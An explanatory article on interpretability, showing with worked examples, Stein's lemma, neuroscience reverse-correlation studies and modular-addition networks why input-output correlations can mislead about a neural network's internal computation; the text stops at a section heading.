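# Why input-output correlations mislead about the internal computation of neural networks

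## Networks, correlations and kinds of evidence

A neural network is a function that applies a fixed sequence of arithmetic to its input numbers, producing intermediate numbers and then an output. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but do not write the steps the network ends up performing, and in almost all cases do not understand them. Anyone who wants to explain those steps has to work backwards from the trained network.

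The easiest way to start is to look for correlations. A researcher runs the network on many inputs and checks which properties of the input rise and fall with the output, or with some number inside the network. These correlations describe the network's behaviour on those inputs, but they often tell us less than it seems about how the network computed its output. Some networks depend heavily on parts that correlate with no single input.

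### A small network, worked through

Take a toy spam filter with two inputs: the number of exclamation marks in a message (x₁) and the number of links (x₂). Between input and output sits one layer with two units. A unit is one neuron or, more generally, one coordinate of a layer, and the number it takes on a given input is its activation. Each unit here multiplies the inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

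h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁)

The last layer combines these activations into two logits, the raw scores for the possible answers:

spam = h₁ + h₂

not spam = 3 − h₁

A message with three exclamation marks and one link gives h₁ = 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The other unit's sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so h₂ = 0. The logits are therefore 3 for spam and 0 for not spam. To get probabilities, we raise e to the power of each logit and divide each result by their total. The probability of spam is e³/(e³ + e⁰), or about 95%.

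That calculation is a forward pass. The weights stay the same from one message to the next and only the activations change. A large language model has far more units and layers and some more complex operations, and it produces a logit for every word or word fragment that could come next. But the activations of each layer are still a fixed function of the activations before them.

### Covariance and correlation

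Here is the same network on four messages, with the length of each message added in the last column.

| Message | Exclamation marks | Links | h₁ | h₂ | Spam logit | Not-spam logit | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

The covariance of two variables is the average, over all inputs, of the product of their signed distances from their means. The number of links has a mean of 1, so its distances are −1, 0, 0 and 1. The spam logit has a mean of 2.5, so its distances are −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The products are 2.5, 0, 0 and 2.5, so the covariance is 1.25.

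Covariance depends on the units of measurement: count the links in dozens and it shrinks twelvefold. Dividing by the standard deviations of both variables removes that dependence and gives the correlation:

r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The correlation between links and the spam logit is 1.25 / (0.71 × 1.80), or 0.98. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and its size measures how well a straight line in one variable predicts the other. The line fits perfectly at 1 or −1, and at 0 it does no better than guessing the mean. The correlation also depends on the inputs, so four other messages could give a different value for the same network.

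### What people correlate with what

People most often correlate a property of the input with the output, hoping to learn what the network relies on. In the toy filter, links correlate at 0.98 with the spam logit and exclamation marks at only 0.11, which makes it look as if the filter relies on links. But exclamation marks correlate at −0.94 with the *not-spam* logit, so the result depends on which output one picks. The output can also correlate with a property the network has no access to, as the spam logit does with word count (0.98).

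One can also correlate an input property with the activation of a unit inside the network. People take the result to show what the unit detects. Exclamation marks correlate at 0.94 with h₁ and links at 0.32, so a researcher who saw only the table might label h₁ the exclamation-mark unit. But the formula for h₁ gives the two inputs the same weight. The correlations differ because exclamation marks vary more than links in these four messages.

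The usual way to correlate inputs with activity in a real network is to collect the inputs that most activate a unit and look for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues class the resulting explanations as correlational and list several ways they go wrong. The method tends to produce a plausible explanation even for an arbitrary direction (a weighted combination of units). In one experiment they describe, human annotators interpreted directions in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the example sentences came from.

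Finally, people take the correlation between an activation and the output as a sign of which part of the network produces the result. In the toy filter, h₂ correlates with the spam logit at 0.80 and h₁ at 0.45, although both enter that logit with equal weight.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the same pairings in language models prediction (input to output), encoding (input to activation) and decoding (activation to output). A full account of a unit must cover both what activates it and how its activity affects later computation. Sharkey and colleagues treat even that account as a hypothesis until someone tests it.

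### Why correlations are easy to find

Every activation is a function of the input, so if a unit's activation varies, it varies with some property of the input. A researcher can pair thousands of units with an unlimited number of input properties, and some of those pairs will correlate whatever the network does.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the point with untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. In the AI version, the paper feeds 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, then correlates patterns of activation with whether each review is positive or negative. A number of the correlations pass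 the usual threshold for statistical significance. They are weak, though, and according to the paper would probably not survive a correction for the number of comparisons, so this result illustrates only the familiar problem of testing many things at once.

Another experiment in the same paper is more worrying because its effects are large. It uses probes, small classifiers that learn to read a variable from a network's activations. Probes for sentiment on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But the test could not statistically distinguish their performance at any layer from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the gap did widen towards the later layers. This is probably because the words already contain much of the information and random layers preserve it, which is the explanation the paper gives for a parallel test on parts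 of speech. Good prediction from an activation may therefore reflect the input more than anything the network has learned to do with it.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a device whose mechanism engineers know completely, whereas random networks have no relevant mechanism to find. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, the Atari games console. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it and analysed the recordings as a neuroscientist would analyse recordings from a brain. A small number of transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. In a brain, these would look like cells that respond to brightness. But the wiring shows that none of the five examples in the paper is directly related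 to pixel brightness, and the pattern probably arose from differences between stages of the game.

They also reduced the activity of the whole chip to six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important to a processor, but finding them gave little insight into how the chip processes information. This is perhaps the more uncomfortable result, because here the correlations involved real working parts. Microprocessors differ from neural networks, but the inference from correlation to function is the same, and on the chip we can check it.

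### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which help identify what is missing in these cases. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates them with medicine. What a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom is a question of association. Whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is a question of intervention, since it concerns the effect of an action. What would have happened had one acted differently is a counterfactual question. According to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), lower-level questions can always be answered from a higher level, but in general not the other way round.

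Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, using the example of whether a model refuses a harmful request or complies with it.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refused, and tests whether the activations h at some layer help to predict refusal, y. They do if p(y | h) differs from p(y). Refusal is then decodable from that layer, meaning that a probe can read it off. Joshi and colleagues allow only this conclusion. The result does not show that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer may carry a different concept that affects both h and the refusal. For example, suppose the earlier layer detects violent vocabulary, which shifts h and also triggers the refusal by a separate route. Then h will predict refusals very well without contributing to them.

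An intervention breaks that tie by overwriting the activations h with a chosen value h̃ and letting the rest of the network run as usual. The researcher then compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. Activation patching, the common method, copies h̃ from a run on another prompt. If refusals become more or less frequent, then changing h changes refusal under the conditions of the test. Joshi and colleagues do not claim that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round a refusal).

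Experiments on a microprocessor show why caution is needed before calling anything the mechanism. Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time and found that 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 1,565 were necessary for none, and some of the others were necessary for only one. This is sound interventional evidence, but it would still be absurd to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because these transistors do simple jobs such as adding binary digits.

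A counterfactual question is about a single case. For example, if the model complied with a particular jailbreak prompt, what change to h would have made it refuse that prompt? An answer supports a claim about that forward pass only. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable at present, because they require a model of the underlying causes that specifies what stays fixed while h changes.

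This objection seems too strict for claims about raw activations. In the toy filter, message C had h₁ = 3, and the filter gave it a 95% probability of being spam. If h₁ had been 0, the logits would have been 0 and 3, and the probability would have been about 5%. We can calculate this because the input and the weights are the same in both runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network, together with its distribution of inputs, as a causal model whose variables are the activations. For a language model, we would also have to hold fixed the random draw that picks each word, which is possible in principle. The objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept. To work out what a model would have done if it had not taken a request to be harmful, we need to know which activations amount to taking it to be harmful, and that is usually what is in dispute.

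Researchers sometimes describe one kind of evidence as if it were a stronger kind. Joshi and colleagues examined 185 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and found that 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper calls a patching result "the circuit" for some behaviour. The figure drops to 47% if we don't count phrases that may be mere convention. Language models annotated the claims, with some human checks, and agreed with each other only moderately, so the result is best read as "about half". The study also assessed only wording. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and their results may still be sound.

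*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that all three levels yield distributions of the same form, though with different meanings, when one conditions only on the prompt, the variable at the root of a language model. Nothing inside the model causes the prompt, so the model produces the same distribution of answers whether a given prompt comes from a stranger or from a researcher who types it in on purpose. Correlation can differ from causation when the question is about a single property of the input or an activation inside the network. Properties of an input tend to occur together, as links do with long messages in the table above. Activations all depend on the same input, so they can rise and fall together without affecting one another.

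## What an input-output correlation measures

When a network's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the covariance between the inputs and the output exactly equals the covariance of the inputs times the average slope of the function the network computes. Statisticians call this Stein's lemma.

### Covariance as an average slope

Write x for the list of inputs and f(x) for one output of the network, such as a logit. For Gaussian inputs,

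Cov(x, f(x)) = Σ E[∇f(x)]

The left-hand side is a list with one covariance for each input. Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with the variance of each input on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of inputs off the diagonal. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list of slopes, one for each input. The slope for x₁ is the rate at which the output changes as x₁ increases and the other inputs stay the same. These slopes can vary with x, and E is the average over all x.

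Bloem-Reddy, in *STAT 460/560 Class 16*, a set of university course notes, proves the lemma for a single input with mean 0 and variance 1. The bell curve φ(x) has the slope φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so integration by parts gives

E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x) φ(x) dx = −∫ f(x) φ′(x) dx = ∫ x f(x) φ(x) dx = E[x f(x)]

The last expression is the covariance, because x has mean 0. The lemma applies to ReLU, the function max(0, x) that the spam filter's units use, despite its kink at zero. It does not apply to functions with jumps, or to functions whose slope grows too fast to have a finite average.

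The input covariance matrix Σ depends only on the data. When inputs are correlated, Σ makes each input's covariance with the output depend on the slopes of the others, so an input that the network never uses can still covary with the output. Linear regression removes Σ, because the least-squares coefficients are Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)). With Gaussian inputs, these coefficients equal the network's average slopes.

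The correlation therefore carries information about the effects of intervention, because an average slope is the average effect, per unit of change, of slightly changing one input while holding the others fixed. But very different functions can have the same average slope, and the average slope of a single function can vary greatly with the data.

### The same function on different data

The table shows two functions of a single Gaussian input with variance 1, first when the input has mean 0 and then when it has mean 2. Because the variance is 1, the covariance between input and output equals the function's average slope.

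| Function | Mean of x | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 2 | 4 | 0.94 |
| max(0, x − 2) | 0 | 0.023 | 0.30 |
| max(0, x − 2) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

The function x² has the slope 2x, which is negative on the left of zero and positive on the right. If x is symmetric about zero, the two sides cancel and the covariance is 0, although x fixes the output completely. At a mean of 2 nearly all the slopes are positive, and the correlation is almost perfect. (The product of two inputs can vanish from the correlations in the same way.)

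For max(0, x − 2), the slope is 0 below 2 and 1 above it, so the average slope is the share of inputs above 2. That share is about 2.3% when the input mean is 0 and 50% when it is 2. Moving the mean from 0 to 2 therefore makes the covariance 22 times as large without changing the function.

The correlation rises much less, from 0.30 to 0.86, because it divides by the standard deviation of the output, which also rises. The choice between covariance and correlation therefore matters when measuring how strongly a network responds to an input. The straight line 0.023x responds weakly to every input, while max(0, x − 2) responds strongly to a rare few, yet at mean 0 both have the same covariance with x. Their correlations differ, at 1 and 0.30, but a correlation of 0.30 could also come from a weak dependence in noisy data.

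### When correlation is enough

There is an important case in which correlations recover what the network does with its inputs. Suppose the output depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so that f(x) = g(w·x) for some function g of a single number. A network with one unit has this form, and so does logistic regression. The gradient is then g′(w·x) w, which points along w whatever x is. With Gaussian inputs,

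Cov(x, f(x)) = E[g′(w·x)] Σ w

Regression removes Σ and leaves w times a constant. The researcher does not need to know g, but the constant must not be zero, a condition that *Functional linear and single-index models* (2022) states explicitly for the same kind of estimator. If g is the square function and the inputs have mean 0, the constant is zero and the method cannot recover w.

Input-output data cannot determine the length of w, because doubling w and halving the sensitivity of g leaves every output unchanged. Once the direction of w is known, g is easy to estimate by sorting the inputs into bands with similar values of w·x and averaging the output in each band.

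*A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives a geometric argument for why this works. Reflecting an input across the line through w leaves w·x unchanged, so the input and its mirror image produce the same output. If the input distribution is spherically symmetric, whether or not it is Gaussian, the two are also equally likely. Their components perpendicular to w cancel when added, so the output-weighted average over all such pairs lies along w.

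Without that symmetry, the answer can be badly wrong. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.6), and a researcher sets one input at a time to 1 or −1 while leaving the other at 0. The output is non-zero only when x₁ = 1, so its covariance with x₂ is 0, even though the weight on x₂ is more than half the weight on x₁. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulated neurons. Stimuli with a single non-zero element pulled the estimate towards one of the input axes, and uniformly distributed stimuli pulled it towards a corner of the stimulus space. Collecting more data does not help, because the estimate converges to the wrong direction.

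The bias is often small when there are many inputs. R. A. Fisher noted in the 1930s that least-squares and logistic regression coefficients are proportional when the inputs are Gaussian. In *Scaled Least Squares Estimator for GLMs in Large-Scale Problems*, Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker prove that this remains approximately true for non-Gaussian inputs, in logistic regression and related models, with a largest error that shrinks in proportion to 1/p for p inputs. On the Higgs dataset, with 11 million records and 29 inputs, their rescaled least-squares coefficients gave a test error of 22.40%, against 22.38% for a full logistic regression. These results are reassuring about the method, but they apply to models built around a single weighted sum of the inputs, and most networks are not guaranteed to have that form.

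Even a perfect estimate of w and g doesn't show how the network computes w·x. To get 2x₁ + x₂, one network might compute the weighted sum in a single unit. Another might compute a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ in separate units, then combine them as 1.5a + 0.5b. The two networks produce the same output on every input, so neither correlations nor any other test that uses only inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

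### Reverse correlation in vision research

Neuroscientists have long used these results as an experimental method. *Maximally Informative “Stimulus Energies” in the Analysis of Neural Responses* traces it to de Boer and coworkers, who studied hearing and wanted to separate how the inner ear filters sound from the nonlinear step in which a neuron fires. They called the method reverse correlation. In the visual version, the experimenter shows an animal random flicker, records when a neuron fires (a spike), and averages the stimuli just before each spike. If the stimuli have mean 0, this spike-triggered average is the covariance between stimulus and spike count, divided by the average spike count.

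Input-output correlation works well in the retina. Chichilnisky recorded from cells in macaque retinas and averaged what the screen had shown before each spike. For one cell, the average showed a brightening in a small central region and a slight darkening around it. What the screen had shown more than about 200 milliseconds before a spike did not affect the average.

The method works less well further along, in the primary visual cortex. Simple cells there respond to a feature at a precise position and with a particular polarity, such as a light bar on a dark ground. The standard model of a simple cell has one filter k, a pattern of weights over space and recent time, and a firing rate proportional to max(0, k·s)² for a stimulus s. Complex cells respond to contrast of either polarity and are less sensitive to its exact position. Their standard model adds the squared outputs of two filters,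 so the rate is proportional to (k₁·s)² + (k₂·s)².

Schwartz and colleagues simulated a simple cell and a complex cell, so they could compare the results with the true filters. Each filter had 48 weights, and each model cell received 50,000 random stimuli. The simple cell fired 1,891 times, and averaging the stimuli before those spikes recovered its filter. For the complex cell, the average was close to zero even though the cell fired 4,298 times. For every stimulus that makes this cell fire, the same stimulus with light and dark exchanged is equally likely to do so, and the two cancel in the average. In terms of Stein's lemma, the slope along k₁ is proportional to k₁·s, which averages to zero.

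A researcher who looked only at the average would see no sign that the complex cell responded to the stimulus at all.

### From the mean to the variance

Spike-triggered covariance avoids this problem by measuring the spread of the stimuli that precede spikes instead of their mean. Suppose a cell's firing rate is x², where x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Large positive and large negative values of x both make the cell fire, so the values that precede a spike still average 0, but their variance is 3 instead of 1. In stimulus directions that don't affect the cell's firing, the variance stays at 1.

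A second-order version of Stein's lemma explains the repair. *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026) states it for Gaussian inputs that have mean 0 and variance 1 and do not vary together:

E[(xxᵀ − I) g(w·x)] = E[g″(w·x)] wwᵀ

Here xxᵀ is the table of products of every pair of inputs, and I is the average of that table over all inputs, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The left-hand side measures how much the average products change when inputs with a large output get more weight. On the right, g″ is the curvature of g, the rate at which its slope changes. The function x² has an average slope of 0 but a curvature of 2 everywhere, so weighting inputs by x² changes their variance but not their mean.

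In the simulated complex cell, the stimuli that preceded spikes had clearly raised variance in two of 48 directions. These two directions spanned the same plane as the model's two filters. A filter that suppresses firing lowers the variance in its direction.

In *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells*, Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002) applied this kind of analysis to real complex cells in cats and again found pairs of excitatory directions. In *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) studied 18 simple and 41 complex cells in monkeys. Reverse correlation had seemed to describe the simple cells completely, because the average stimulus gave a clear filter. But the covariance analysis found between one and three additional excitatory filters in every simple cell. Across both types, 41 of the 59 cells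 also had suppressive filters.

These extra filters could have been artefacts, since Rust and colleagues used bars that were either light or dark, and the covariance method is only guaranteed to be consistent for Gaussian stimuli. When Schwartz and colleagues tested a model cell with two suppressive filters on binary stimuli, the analysis returned four. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) later extended the method to some other stimulus distributions. Rust and colleagues tested their result more directly, by turning the recovered filters into movies and showing them to some of the cells. One complex cell responded strongly to the movie of its sixth filter, where the standard two-filter model predicted only a weak response, which is good evidence that the filter mattered, at least in that cell.

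Both analyses miss some functions. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and average curvature of x³ − 3x are both 0, even though x again determines the output. Schwartz and colleagues accept that such cases can exist in theory but say that most known nonlinearities in neurons change the mean, the variance or both. It is less clear that we can assume the same of trained networks.

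The recovered filters may also differ from the ones the cell uses. Many sets of filters span the same space and, with a suitable rule for combining them, produce identical responses. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with four filters of different orientations. The cell set negative filter outputs to zero, squared the rest and added the results. The average stimulus before a spike looked like a spot with a surround, which had no orientation and resembled none of the four filters.

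The same mathematics applies to artificial networks, where one can calculate the averages from the weights instead of estimating them from samples. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) does this for networks with a single hidden layer, deriving the linear and quadratic functions that best fit them on Gaussian inputs. For networks trained on the easy task of classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the quadratic fit explained well over 95% of the variance in the output. The fits also helped to predict how the networks fail, since small image changes designed using the polynomials fooled the original networks too.

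### Factorial experiments on language models

The words in a prompt do not follow a bell curve, but a researcher who chooses the inputs can avoid this problem. Suppose the researcher independently includes (+1) or omits (−1) each of several optional instructions, with equal probability. The covariance between one instruction and the score of the answer is then exactly half the difference between the average scores with and without that instruction. This half-difference is the discrete counterpart of an average slope, and the equality holds whatever function the model computes.

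Political scientists measure something similar, called the average marginal component effect, in conjoint experiments, which ask people to judge profiles that combine many attributes. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) uses it to examine whether language models can stand in for human participants. An attribute's effect is an average over the other attributes in the profiles, so it can change if the experimenter changes how often those attributes occur.

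A factorial design tests combinations of factors systematically. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crosses three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, which makes 27 conditions. It describes a main effect as a factor's average influence, but its formula for interactions uses effects "measured in isolation", which means changing one factor from a fixed baseline. An effect measured from a single baseline can differ from the average whenever the factors interact.

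Such differences can be substantial in practice. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) studied systems in which a language model answers questions using documents retrieved by a search step. The experiment varied eight settings across 167 configurations, enough to estimate 22 main effects (a setting with several options has more than one) and all 28 pairwise interactions. The key interaction, between settings labelled QueryAug and AgenticGate, had an η² (a measure of the share of variance that an effect accounts for) of 0.191, with p < 0.001. The average effect of either setting could therefore be a poor guide to its effect in a particular configuration. The size of the interaction is less certain than its existence, because the number of runs per cell ranged from one to seven, and the paper advises caution with effect sizes from such an unbalanced design. The experiment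 varied the search pipeline and not the wording of the prompts, so its averages describe the whole system and not the language model alone.

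## Inputs that matter only in combination

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A simple example is y = x₁x₂, where each input is either 1 or −1. The output is 1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ.

### The product of two inputs

| x₁ | x₂ | y | Change in y if x₁ flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | +2 |
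| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Suppose y = x₁x₂, where each input is 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally likely. For either value of x₁, y is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the correlation between x₁ and y is 0. The same is true of x₂. But flipping the sign of either input alone always flips the sign of y. The slope of y in x₁ is x₂, which is 1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, so the average slope is also 0.

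If x₁ stays balanced but x₂ is 1 in 90% of cases, the average slope for x₁ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its correlation with y is also 0.8. The correlation for x₂ stays at 0, because its slope is x₁, which still averages 0. The formula treats the two inputs identically and has no term for x₁ alone, so the main effect of 0.8 comes from the imbalance of x₂ in the data. A researcher who saw only the two correlations would probably conclude, wrongly, that the function mostly copies x₁ and ignores x₂.

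Two ReLU units are enough to compute the product exactly:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

The two units sum to the absolute value of x₁ + x₂, which is 2 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ. With balanced inputs, the first unit correlates at 0.58 with each input and the second at −0.58. These correlations cancel when the last layer adds the units. They also describe the units poorly, since the first unit is active only when both inputs are 1.

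Parity extends the product to n inputs, y = x₁x₂…xₙ. If the inputs are balanced and independent, knowing n − 1 of them doesn't help predict y, because the missing input is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Any test that uses fewer than all n inputs will therefore find no relationship with y. With three or more inputs, even a factorial experiment that estimates every pairwise interaction will miss it. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, and only the full set predicts y.

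Unbalanced data produces a weaker main effect here than in the two-input case. If x₁ is balanced and ten other inputs are each 1 in 90% of cases, the correlation between x₁ and y is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

### Adding on a clock face

Neural networks can learn functions of this kind. The most closely studied example is modular addition, (a + b) mod p, which is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. When p = 12, as on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 gives 2.

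Suppose a and b are independent, and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to p − 1. Then whatever the value of a, the answer, (a + b) mod p, is equally likely to be any of the p possibilities. So a alone gives no information about the answer, which is a stronger statement than zero correlation. Yet with b fixed, adding 1 to a always raises the answer by 1, or wraps it from p − 1 to 0. As with the product, the correlation depends on the choice of data. If p is 59 and both numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 29, the sum never wraps around, and a correlates with the answer at 0.71.

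Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind large language models) on modular addition with p = 59. Such a network first replaces each number with an embedding, a learned list of values. In the networks they analysed in detail, the embeddings lay on circles, with the number a at the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

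The whole number k sets the angle between one number and the next on the circle. With 12 numbers and k = 1, the numbers would be arranged like the hours on a clock face, 30° apart. Each network learned several circles with different values of k.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But in the wider set of networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy passed a strict test of circularity, as did between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team did not analyze in detail.

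### Clock and Pizza

Given circular embeddings, there are at least two ways to get the answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described one of them, now known as the Clock, which adds the two angles using the trigonometric identities

cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = cos w(a + b)

sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb = sin w(a + b)

This requires the network to multiply values from a by values from b. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can do that because it multiplies activations by weights that themselves depend on the input. The network then compares the resulting point with the position of each candidate answer c. The logit for c is

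cos w(a + b − c)

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

The other algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza, averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying them. The midpoint is

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint of the two inputs lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of their sum. On a clock face, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock, in the opposite direction along the same line. Each answer therefore has its own line, or its own pair of opposite pizza slices.

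To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle, so that both ends of the line give the same result. Absolute values can do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units make an absolute value just as they did for the product above. The logit for c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish them, although the answers are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is 59, but some come close. Using several circles helps because numbers that are far apart on one circle may be near each other on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%; with three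 circles, it was 91.4%.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights they fixed at a constant, which removes the easy way to multiply.

"The Clock and the Pizza" computes the gradient of a logit with respect to the embeddings of the two inputs, a and b. In the Pizza, the logit depends on the embeddings only through their sum, so the two gradients are identical. In the Clock, the gradient for a depends on the embedding of b and vice versa, just as the slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂. The average cosine similarity between the gradients (1 means they point the same way) was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

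They then tested whether the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula implies. They divided the typical spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. This ratio is near 0 if the difference accounts for almost all the variation in the logits. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

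Finally, "The Clock and the Pizza" isolates single circles in the constant-attention network and compares the network's logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explains 99% of the variance and the Clock formula explains 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, the Clock formula would look like a fairly good explanation.

Both networks answer correctly, so a table of all 3,481 possible sums would be the same for each, but their logits differ. Averaged over b, the Clock formula gives 0 for every a, while the Pizza formula gives about 0.21 cos w(2a − c), because the midpoint is furthest from the centre when b is close to a. Knowing a alone therefore helps predict the Pizza network's logits but not its answers. Even for the logits, a linear correlation with a would be a poor way to detect the dependence, because it is periodic.

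It is less certain that these are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the original trained networks and examined the weighted sums, before ReLU, in groups of units that respond to the same k. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as averaging would produce. The Clock should produce only the rim. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

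*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas are at most variants of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. On this account, each value of k narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate common to all the sets.

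The disc is good evidence that the ordinary transformer is not a pure Clock. But the differences in gradients and logits were also measured in trained networks, and a shared disc does not by itself explain them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives the two embeddings side by side. Its units formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which needs four dimensions and keeps the positions of a and b separate. So networks trained on the same task can represent it differently inside, even if we call them all the same algorithm.

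### Dividing an output among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its part in a single output, such as one pixel's part in a diagnosis from an X-ray. It seems to avoid the failures of correlation because it explains one output at a time instead of averaging over a dataset.

The simplest method uses the gradient for each input as that input's score. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. Each input's score is its average gradient times its total change from the baseline.

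Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a payoff among players. For a neural network, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. SHAP, the popular version for machine learning, fills in the inputs not yet added by averaging over a baseline distribution, usually the training data.

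For y = x₁x₂ at the point x₁ = x₂ = 1, write v for the average output when only the listed inputs are fixed at 1. With balanced data, v(none) = v(x₁) = v(x₂) = 0 and v(x₁, x₂) = 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is

½[v(x₁) − v(none)] + ½[v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₂)] = ½(0) + ½(1) = ½

By symmetry, x₂ also gets ½. These scores are better than the correlation of 0 because they show that both inputs matter. But the function ½x₁ + ½x₂ gets the same scores at this point, and its inputs do not interact. Flipping x₁ would change that function from 1 to 0, whereas it changes the product from 1 to −1.

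The scores also depend on the method and the baseline. All the rows below describe the same function at the same point.

| Method | Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | x₁ = x₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | Both inputs balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | x₁ balanced, x₂ = 1 in 90% of cases | 0.9 | 0.1 |

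In the third row, the output at the baseline is also 1, so there is no difference in output to divide between the inputs. The slopes along the path run from −1 to 1 and cancel. In the last row, the baseline data bring back the main effect of 0.8, and x₁ gets nine times the score of x₂.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

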